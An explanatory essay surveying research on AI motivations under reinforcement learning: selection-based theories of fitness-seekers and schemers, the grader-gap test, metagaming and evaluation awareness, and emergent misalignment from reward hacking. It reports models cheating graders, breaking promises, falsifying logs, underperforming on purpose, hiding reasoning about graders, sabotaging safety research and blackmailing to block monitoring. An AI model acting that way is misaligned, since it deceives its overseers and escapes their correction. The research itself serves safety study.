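A model motivated by reward and a model that has learned many tricks can earn the same score. If enough training always turned the second kind into the first, developers who trained on quite different tasks would get models with the same motivation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) sets out a framework for judging how likely that is.

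They treat a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that affect what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions based on a prediction that they will bring about some result. The result can be as large as gaining long-term power or as small as closing every open bracket.

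### Motives that score equally well

The running example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. In a causal diagram of this example, the agent's actions affect the tests and the reward model's score, these two determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence in deployment. That influence affects later events, such as how much power the agent gains. To judge how strongly training favours a motive, one finds the motive's goal on the diagram and asks whether an agent pursuing that goal would also increase its own influence in deployment.

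The answer can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If it can raise the number only by passing tests, training strengthens this motive. If it can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, training doesn't reinforce the editing, and the motive loses its advantage.

Three families of motive do as well as possible in this diagram.

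| Family | What it wants | Likely behaviour in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, selection, or something that leads almost directly to selection | Continue to do whatever seems likely to be reinforced |
| Schemers | A later result that requires influence in deployment | Try to gain long-term power, whatever the final goal |
| Mixtures of narrower drives | Many smaller things that together earn the highest reward | Depends on the particular drives |

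All three would exploit the same faulty test, so training scores give no reason to expect one rather than another. A model that sincerely wants to follow instructions scores lower whenever the grader rewards disobedience. That motivation might survive anyway, because training seldom reaches the highest possible reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without ever trying some of the hacks that would have earned them more reward.

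They compare the process to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses that began with different probabilities. Suppose the odds between fitness-seeking, scheming and a mixture of drives start at 1 to 2 to 7. If all three earn the same reward, the odds stay the same however long training lasts, so something other than reward has to determine which one results.

Several tendencies could affect which motivation training produces, and they favour different ones. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general goal could take up less of the network than hundreds of specific drives. Speed may favour the drives, because a rule like "copy the expected output" needs no reasoning about reward. A schemer has the longest chain of reasoning, from its distant goal to influence to reward. If training only ever requires it to get reward, the rest of the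 chain may disappear, leaving a reward-seeker.

Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to earn reward now, so counting goals seems to favour schemers. A commenter objects that such counts are uninformative without an account of which goals networks tend to learn. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about counting reward functions. Nobody knows how to weigh these tendencies against each other, so the framework does not predict a single motivation.

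The framework also leaves out some influences. Developers test their models and change the training if they dislike the results, so reward alone doesn't determine which patterns survive. An early penalty might permanently stop a model from trying a particular hack, even if a subtler version would have been rewarded. Oliver Habryka commented that the framework omits reflection, in which a system thinks about its own motives and revises them. Habryka expects this to be one of the main influences on powerful AIs, and Mallen agreed in 2026 that it might be the dominant one. Reflection could make systems more alike if they reach the same conclusions, or less alike if each builds on different drives.

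### Why varied training might favour thinking about reward

Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that training on many kinds of task would leave a model with only narrow drives. When such a model is given a task that none of its drives suit, but knows what would earn reward, training pushes it towards a more general motive. Varied tasks do not guarantee a general motive, because developers might use only a handful of graders, and a model could learn a separate drive for each grader.

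*Physics of RL* turns the argument into a mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. If p is the probability of the first kind, the expected reward is

pS + (1 − p)L.

S is the average reward when the model reasons about reward, and L is the average reward when it relies on task-specific skill. The skill gap is S − L. Training raises p while the gap is positive and improves both skills with practice. Learnability is how quickly each skill improves, and transfer is how much a change in one environment (a type of task with its own grader) carries over to others.

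Suppose S is 0.9, L is 0.5 and p is one in 1,000. In a single environment, 999 attempts in 1,000 train the task-specific skill, which may catch up before p rises noticeably. If it does, the gap between S and L closes and training no longer raises p. Reward reasoning can prevail in a single environment only if the task-specific skill improves slowly enough, or if S rises so fast that it overtakes L.

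Training in more environments favours the habit of thinking about reward over task-specific skill, if the habit transfers well between environments and the skill doesn't. The model then has to learn each task's skill separately, while every environment strengthens the same habit.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Under the policy-gradient rule, 1/p falls at a rate proportional to the skill gap as long as p is small. Suppose that training in one environment lowers 1/p by 10 before the task-specific skill catches up. If p starts at one in 1,000, 1/p drops only from 1,000 to 990. But if the habit transfers completely, training in 100 environments lowers 1/p a hundred times as fast, so reward reasoning becomes common before the gap closes in any of them.

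| Starting probability of reasoning about reward | Environments needed for it to win |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | About 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 |

If only a tenth of each change in the habit carries over to other environments, the number of environments in the middle row rises from 100 to about 1,000.

*Physics of RL* calls the number needed the critical diversity. In the paper's fuller model, the critical diversity is also roughly a straight line when plotted against the starting probability on log-log axes. This relationship held in simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments, where transfer was stronger between similar environments. The simulations assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills.

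The best argument that the details of training don't matter is that different training runs might produce the same motivation. Two developers might train on entirely different tasks and both get reward-seekers, because thinking about the grader earns reward on a wider range of tasks than any specific skill that either set teaches. The essay compares this to physics, where most microscopic details stop mattering at large scales and a few quantities describe what happens.

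But one of those quantities, the skill gap, depends on the reward. In the earlier example of graders who misjudge two answers in 100, the skill gap is 0.02 instead of 0.4. If this smaller gap takes as long to close, reward reasoning needs about 20 times as many environments to win. And if reasoning about reward makes the model worse at its tasks and S improves slowly, every environment trains the model to do less of it, so transfer works against the habit.

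### Objections to the model

The essay calls its own assumptions strong and unrealistic. It treats the habit as a single quantity that is either present or absent in each attempt, and adds up the transfers from different environments. It also assumes that practice without thinking about reward does nothing for S. But a model that learns to write better code can still use that skill while thinking about the tests. The essay suggests that allowing for this transfer of skill would make it easier for reward reasoning to win.

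One reader instead concludes from the same point that reasoning about reward may not be worth learning if it mostly relies on skills the model already has. The mathematical model leaves out the difficulty of learning or using this reasoning. The reader adds that including this difficulty could also favour reasoning about reward, because one general skill may be easier to learn than thousands of narrow ones.

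The same reader's more damaging objection is that arithmetic also works across many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Checking one's work and reading the instructions carefully probably transfer well too. Variety in tasks therefore favours general habits, whether or not they involve reward. The mathematical model compares reward reasoning with skills that hardly transfer, so it doesn't show that reward reasoning would beat a general habit of doing the job properly. Reward reasoning might still have an advantage where graders make mistakes, since a careful worker would not exploit those mistakes.

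The essay proposes testing the theory on language models with known skill gaps, training them first on one environment at a time and then on several together. Finding that a lower starting probability of reward reasoning is enough with more environments would support the theory. The starting probability would still matter, and it comes from what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

### Early leads

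Reinforcement learning changes the relative odds of two motives that earn the same reward, whereas Bayesian updating would preserve them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the AI safety research group Geodesic, explains why. The average update to a strategy is proportional to its probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Two strategies with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the more probable one gets the larger update.

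Suppose a model fails 70% of its tasks, solves 20% from a wish to help the user, and solves 10% from a wish for a high score. Successes earn 1 and failures earn 0, so both motives have an advantage of 0.7. The wish to help gets an update of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the wish for a high score gets 0.07. With a step size of 1, the ratio of the first motive's frequency to the second's rises from 2 to about 2.15, and it keeps rising with further updates.

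*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves two facts about an idealised version of this process, in which training changes only the proportions of a fixed set of strategies. The share of every strategy with less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero, and among the strategies that tie for the highest reward, any lead keeps growing. More optimisation therefore eventually eliminates a motive that leads to less reward, but it cannot remove the influence of the starting point on motives that lead to equal reward.

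A model can take a long time to learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts earn 0.8 on average because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1. The model learns to hack if the two start out equally common, but if the hack starts out rare, it first learns to work honestly and then switches to hacking with enough further training. With a step size of 0.1, a hack that starts with a chance of one in 1,000 needs about 25,000 average updates to become as common as honest work. A hack that starts at one in a million needs about 25 million, and a real training run might end long before then.

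Real training also uses a limited number of attempts at each step, so chance affects the result. Geodesic simulated runs in which two equally rewarded strategies began with equal probability. Different runs ended with different mixtures of the two, and the variation was greater with larger steps and smaller batches of attempts. Two training runs with the same rewards, tasks and starting model could therefore produce different motives.

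Experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues show how the tasks can determine which strategy survives. They taught a small version of Google's Gemma 3 model to answer as either of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are identical apart from the label. After this preparation, the model answered as each character about half the time.

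Reinforcement learning on questions with the label A, with reward only for correct answers, then turned the model into Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions with the label B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B instead turned it into Bob. In a larger version with 20 characters, each willing to answer questions with three of six labels, training on A, D and F selected the one character that answered all three.

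A version with dates shows that adding newer tasks may not help. Each character answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training the model on questions from 2025 and then 2026 made it answer questions from those years, but its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

These results are evidence against the idea that all training produces the same motivation. But the researchers put the characters into the model themselves, so we can't infer how many competing motives an ordinary model has before reinforcement learning, or how separate those motives are.

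In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then gave most of them a second goal. They then put 108 of these agents in new mazes that each had two objects to choose between. By giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even in situations where training had not required any.

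The agents kept some attraction to features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as both being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of training could then change their final preferences a good deal, so the same two tasks led to different goals. However, the agents were simple image-processing networks with no concept of reward.

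*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that developers could also use such effects by influencing which motives a model tries early on. It argues that this need not stop the model from earning high rewards, because reward determines motives even less than it determines actions. The essay calls the existing evidence for this suggestive rather than decisive.

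### Three ways of wanting to score well

Even if every training run produced a fitness-seeker, the systems might not act alike. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research distinguishes three main kinds in the essay *Fitness-Seekers*. One wants a high reward for the whole episode, another wants a high return on the action it is taking now, and a third wants influence in deployment and will give up reward to get it.

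The return on an action is the discounted sum of the rewards from that action onwards. Language-model training usually gives a single reward at the end of the episode and doesn't discount it. The return on every action then equals the reward for the episode, so the first two kinds of agent behave identically and training cannot favour one over the other.

When an agent also gets a reward midway through an episode, maximising reward on the episode and maximising return can favour different choices. Suppose a coding agent has to choose a design for a program. It gets one reward for a draft after five steps and another for the finished program after ten. "Reward on the episode" has no settled meaning when there is more than one reward, so here it means the undiscounted total. The return uses a discount factor of 0.9.

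| Design | Draft reward | Final reward | Total for the episode | Return on the choice | Chance of deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4.2 | 30% |
| Thorough | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Easy to inspect | 3 | 4 | 7 | 3.2 | 90% |

The agent that wants reward on the episode chooses the thorough design. The agent that wants return on its action chooses the quick design, because most of that design's reward comes early. The agent that wants influence chooses the design that is easy to inspect, since developers are most likely to deploy a model whose code they can check. If the only reward came at the end, the first two agents would both choose the thorough design.

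Discounting alone does not make the return-seeker's later actions conflict with its earlier ones. After the draft, it still weighs the remaining rewards in the same proportions as it did when making the original choice. But suppose an agent gets a chance at step seven to raise the draft's score retroactively. An agent that seeks the episode's total reward would take it, because the higher score would increase that total. The return-seeker would have no reason to, since the return on an action at step seven counts only rewards from that step on.

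Common training methods can also favour one kind of motivation over another. Some algorithms clip their updates, which limits how much a single step can change the probability of an action. Suppose, for simplicity, that any return above 5 has the same effect on the model as a return of 5. A 10% chance of 100 has an expected return of 10, so a return-seeker would prefer it to a certain 5. But on average the gamble produces only a tenth as much reinforcement as the certain 5. An agent that cared directly about its future influence would take the certain 5 and could outcompete the return-seeker.

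Developers might be able to tell some of these agents apart with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They put the model in an isolated environment, truthfully offer it control of its own reward, and see what it does. An agent that wants reward on the episode should take the offer even if it knows the developers will retrain it afterwards, while an agent that wants influence should decline. The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers keep retraining every model that takes it, they may select for models that want influence, or for reward-seekers that have learned not to trust such offers.

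How developers respond to a model's behaviour can change which kind of fitness-seeker they get. Two companies that began with reward-seekers could end up with systems that make opposite choices when offered the same reward.

### Where an episode ends

Two agents that both want reward on the episode can also differ in how long that episode is. Earlier, an agent gave up on seizing its score because doing so would have taken three days and its episode lasted one. The boundary is less obvious for a real language model. Redwood Research points out that the actions sharing a reward can cover less or more than one conversation. If a model writes code and then reviews it in the same conversation, with a separate reward for each task, those are two episodes. If a single reward depends on work from several conversations, they all belong to the same episode.

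Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an episode*, defines an episode as the span of time to which training is directly sensitive. A short episode does not guarantee short-term goals. Suppose a company rewards its model today for actions that people judge likely to increase profit over the coming years. The model might learn to want today's reward. But if the judges are good enough, it could get the most reward by caring about long-term profit, a goal that extends far beyond the episode.

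A reward-seeker could also care about reward in other episodes. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Woodruff and Mallen (2026) suggest that models may begin this way because their training text usually describes an AI as one individual, however many copies of it there are. A model that thinks of itself as all of its copies might want reward for each of them.

Whether training removes a model's concern for episodes other than its own depends on how the episodes interact. If several copies of a model work on the same software and each gets reward only for its own part, a copy that stops to help another loses reward, so training pushes it towards caring only about its own episode. If the episodes are isolated, the wider concern doesn't reduce its reward and may survive. A model might also learn to hide its wider concern so that training doesn't remove it.

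Woodruff and Mallen give a 55% probability that a near-future reward-seeker would care only about the current episode, 25% that it would care about other episodes and protect that goal from training, and 20% that it would care about other episodes but not protect the goal. These are subjective estimates, but they show how unsure the two are about the form even a single motive would take. The differences matter because an agent that wants reward for all its future copies has reasons to seek lasting power that an agent that cares only about the next hour lacks.

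### When no reward is coming

Most deployed models receive no reward, so it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do once deployed. If developers continue to train the model on its real work, this uncertainty mostly disappears. Otherwise, the model might consider how it could still be in training, however unlikely that seems, and do what would earn reward in that case. Redwood Research calls this conditioning on being in training.

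Suppose an agent is 99% sure that nobody will score its next answer. Its wish for reward favours an impressive but wrong answer by 10 points, and a weaker wish to help favours a plain, correct answer by 1 point. If the agent conditions on being in training, it acts as if the answer will be scored and gives the wrong one. If it instead multiplies its wish for reward by the 1% chance of being scored, that wish favours the wrong answer by only 0.1 points, so the agent gives the correct one.

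Training favours the first agent if the second sometimes mistakenly believes during training that it isn't being scored, because the second then tries less hard and loses reward. But if nothing in training looks as much like deployment as deployment itself does, training has little chance to correct the second agent, and its other motives will affect its behaviour once it is deployed. Those motives could come from its training text, its earlier training or its developers' attempts to give it a good character, all of which vary between models.

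Motives may also change during deployment. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that an agent that gets no reward may see little sense in wanting it, and so could reconsider what it wants. If even one copy of the agent adopted an ambitious long-term goal, it might pass the goal to others through shared notes or memory. The copies' eventual motives would then depend partly on the work they do and what they write to one another.

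The same essay predicts that fitness-seekers will adapt quickly when the reward changes, because they mainly need to learn what the new grader rewards. If they trust their developers, a description in the prompt might be enough. Two reward-seekers with different training could then act alike when given the same description. Without a description, each would have to guess what the grader rewards, and an agent trained on unit tests might guess very differently from an agent trained on human ratings.

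## Do current models act on what they think is rewarded?

If a reward-seeker acts on what it believes its grader rewards, changing that belief should change what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, mostly from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that during one OpenAI training run the model increasingly sided with its grader against its users and developers.

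### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to give a model a belief about its grader is to state that belief in the prompt. This is unreliable because capable models often recognise the test. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saw that a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, it decided that this was a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. A model loyal to the user might do this, but so would a reward-seeker that thought the real grader rewarded loyalty.

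Højmark and colleagues instead train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader has a particular preference. The documents describe the preference but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

The first experiments used three trivial preferences about code. One was whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program fail. In each case, neither option is more correct, so the model has little reason to switch except what it thinks is rewarded.

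Teaching the model only the grader's preference isn't enough, because the model may infer that other people share that preference. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law, so it wrote comprehensions.

So each copy of the model learns about two authorities who disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

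R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where f is a feature such as comprehensions, R is the share of solutions that have it, G is the grader and D is the rival authority. The table shows the gap for three imaginary models.

| Model | Uses comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Uses comprehensions when users prefer them | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
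| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The third model likes comprehensions, but this doesn't affect its gap because the liking is the same in both copies.

Percentage points can understate a change near 0% or 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% is four points, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. For averages over several features, the researchers therefore use the difference in log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)). By this measure, a rise from 95% to 99% counts as 1.65, and a rise from 51% to 55% counts as 0.16. The first model's gap is about 2.2.

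### Can the test find a known preference?

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

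On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing training had worked less well than the other two. This is plausible, but the result means that a small positive gap doesn't prove that a model cares more about its grader than about its users. Changes between versions of one model are more informative, because a bias in the documents, such as making the grader's preferences more believable, should affect both.

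A gap of zero is also hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and on complex tasks the models often failed to recall what they had learned. More capable models may also recognise that the belief was planted.

### The grader gap grew during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or versions of a model saved at different points in training, from the reinforcement learning that built up the abilities of OpenAI's o3. None had received safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws about coding style.

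Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints. The estimated probability that the gap grew was 1.000 in each case. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a task that involves making a promise. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on ordinary programming exercises and tasks with ethical dilemmas.

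The gap might have grown because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better. The other pairs stayed steady, which shows that the model wasn't becoming more obedient to authorities in general. But this doesn't fully rule out better absorption, because a model that had always favoured its grader would also show a growing gap if it only got better at remembering what the grader wanted. The researchers examined this and several other explanations separately and found that none adequately accounts for the growth. I think increased reward-seeking is the most likely explanation, though the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short, simple tasks.

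### Keeping a promise when honesty pays

The same method can test honesty. In one coding task, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and it can get them only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then break the promise or leave the task unfinished. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

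| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late checkpoint was more or less honest than the other therefore depended on what it believed. The copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so even when it behaved well, it followed the grader rather than its developer. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report.

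The late checkpoint broke promises about as often as it originally had after learning that the grader rewards finishing, but far less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The documents evidently do more than change one belief, which is another reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original.

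### Models that learned to cheat

If the test measures reward-seeking, models that have learned to cheat for reward should score higher on it. Redwood Research supplied two such models, which had learned to edit the tests that graded their code. The table gives the grader gap for comprehensions on the short Python tasks.

| Model | Average gap before learning to cheat | Average gap after | Gap against users, before and after |
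| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points | 29 and 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points | 0 and 7 points |

The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Independently of the test, Redwood Research also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi had.

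Comparing the two models with each other is less precise than comparing each model with its earlier version. The documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi comes from another company, so its behaviour may depend less on either. Still, the two models already differed before they learned to cheat, and similar training made the difference much larger.

### When reward-seeking makes the reward matter more

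The grader gap measures how much a model's behaviour changes when its belief about the reward changes. If the details of the reward made no difference to a model, the gap would be zero. In the o3 run, more training made the gap larger, so at least at this level of capability, a stronger reward-seeker is more sensitive to what it thinks the reward is.

However, the rewards a model received in the past may matter less. The late checkpoint followed preferences about quotation marks and loops that it had learned from invented documents, not from being rewarded for them. This fits Redwood Research's prediction that fitness-seekers will adapt quickly to a new grader. The most defensible form of the irrelevance claim for current models is therefore that reward-seekers with different training act alike if they share beliefs about their grader. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this. A direct test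 would train models on different tasks, give them the same beliefs and see whether their behaviour converged. The closest existing comparison is between the two cheating models, whose responses differed greatly.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic shows that a model's beliefs about reward can lead to behaviour it wasn't trained on. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model on documents about invented biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also began to exploit others that it had only read about, which wouldn't be explained by a separate habit learned for each trained bias.

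The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this motive, because the researchers set out to create it. But it does show that a model can extend its pursuit of reward to cases where it has never received any. The biases were also fictional, so a model that added chocolate to a recipe because of them might not get a higher score from any real grader.

### Thinking about the grader

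Another study of the same o3 run, OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), looked at the model's written reasoning. The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move with knowledge from outside the game. A language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, such as hidden tests or a monitor that might read its answer.

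The model recognised alignment tests as such in 2% of samples at the start of the run and 20.6% by the end, although it had not trained on tests of this kind. On hard engineering tasks it never took the situation for an alignment test, but metagaming in the broader sense also increased. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

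Incentives do seem to matter. In another test, the researchers told the model that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. As training went on, the model reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. When the researchers instead said that a low score would block deployment, this increase disappeared.

A model can reason about its grader without acting on what it thinks the grader rewards. In a test where the model can lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it reasoned more about oversight and reward as the run went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. So counting how often a model mentions its grader is a poor substitute for measuring the grader gap.

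Alignment training had very different effects on different tests, as the table shows. "Before" is o3 at the end of the training run that built up its abilities, and "after" is the model that OpenAI released.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

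The first row looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On a third test, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

In everyday use, visible metagaming is rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. These figures come from different models and leave out any metagaming the models didn't write down. Metagaming can be hard to count even in written reasoning, because the o3 checkpoints came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging them.

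### Is reward the goal or a means?

The grader gap doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Only a model that values reward as a means has a reason to stop cooperating once reward no longer serves that goal.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) studied the o3 checkpoints in a setting meant to be too simple to confuse them. The prompt contained an instruction and a hint that breaking it by giving an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It responded to what the hint meant, since it also followed hints about a "score" or a "grade" but not about a "cost" or a "loss". It also deciphered a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

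The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint when told that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to. It also sometimes did so when warned that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. In some cases, it reasoned its way to the conclusion that the warning was a bluff.

One of the researchers disagrees with the many people who took the model to be simply seeking reward on the current episode, a reading that made the results less worrying. The researcher wrote in the comments that "we can't tell what it is". The usual way to identify a model's motive is to give it a chance to reveal it, but this model responded to almost any mention of reward with long, convoluted reasoning about what the developers wanted it to think, which fits nearly any motive.

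Another commenter replied that the toy environment is itself such an offer. A schemer, or a model that wanted influence after deployment, would be foolish to reveal its misbehaviour for the sake of an odd number. The researcher answered that the model had not yet had any safety training, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. The model might also reason, correctly, that developers wouldn't do expensive retraining over a trick in a toy test.

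I think the researcher is right that the test can't distinguish between the motives, because the model had so little to lose by cheating. The researcher also doubts that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, since it couldn't yet do long tasks. The worry is that people will treat the same kind of evidence as reassuring in a later model that can do long tasks.

### What the system cards report

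Anthropic's system cards, which report on the testing of new models, now cover grader awareness. A model has grader awareness if it represents the fact that something will grade it, whether or not it acts on this. As Højmark and colleagues recount, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

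Anthropic (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model, reason about being graded at a significant rate, and that this reasoning is "not always verbalized". Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the card, reports hidden grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader, and active exploitation of the grader in about 6%. These environments were especially likely to produce grader awareness, so the 24% isn't comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8.

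When Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with thinking about the grader, the model earned less reward in training, which shows that grader awareness was affecting its behaviour. But the effects were mostly superficial changes in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour. This is much milder than the late o3 checkpoint's willingness to break promises.

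Such measurements may get harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The card treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The next release, Fable 5.2, also seems more responsive to what people tell it about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

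The author calls this work very tentative. The line might make a reward-seeker think that honesty will be graded, but it might also show a well-meaning model that nobody wants the shortcut. The researcher also found that Fable 5.2 sometimes lied about what its code did, so it was less honest on these tasks than it appeared.

Anthropic's own measurements show a similar pattern for evaluation awareness, which concerns tests in general rather than graders. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10, meaning that the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to something it chose to do. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour,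 or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can work out from the audit how the model would behave when it thinks no one is testing it.

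## How far does learned reward hacking spread beyond the training tasks?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might then cheat at other tasks, as a model that wanted reward would. It might also start behaving badly in ways that earn no reward, such as helping criminals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The irrelevance claim is mostly about whether cheating spreads. If strong training on any tasks produces the same desire for reward, a model that learned to cheat at coding should look for exploits in any task that is scored.

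### From cheating at code to sabotage

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on some of the company's real coding tasks, which it could pass by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They first told the model about some exploits, through either invented documents or hints in the prompt. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious actors, faked agreement with its developers' aims and tried to sabotage safety research, none of which training had rewarded.

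Three measures each prevented most of this: stopping the model from cheating, giving it safety training in many kinds of situations, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable. The last is called inoculation prompting.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail, and described some exploits in the prompt. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a new monitor. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to, or when the exploits were removed from training.

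Cheating can also spread when a model only imitates examples of it. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers instead of finding its own by trial and error. Many of their examples had nothing to do with computers. Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, quotes one in which a user asks for a heartfelt thank-you note and says a program will score it by counting words such as "grateful". The answer repeats those words over and over. Taylor's models then cheated at unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones with more serious exploits, and some became misaligned in other ways.

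### Weaker effects in other models

The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment in 2026 with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models (20 and 120 billion). The institute trained them on programming-contest problems with three known exploits. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models had only read about the exploits in documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the gpt-oss models didn't.

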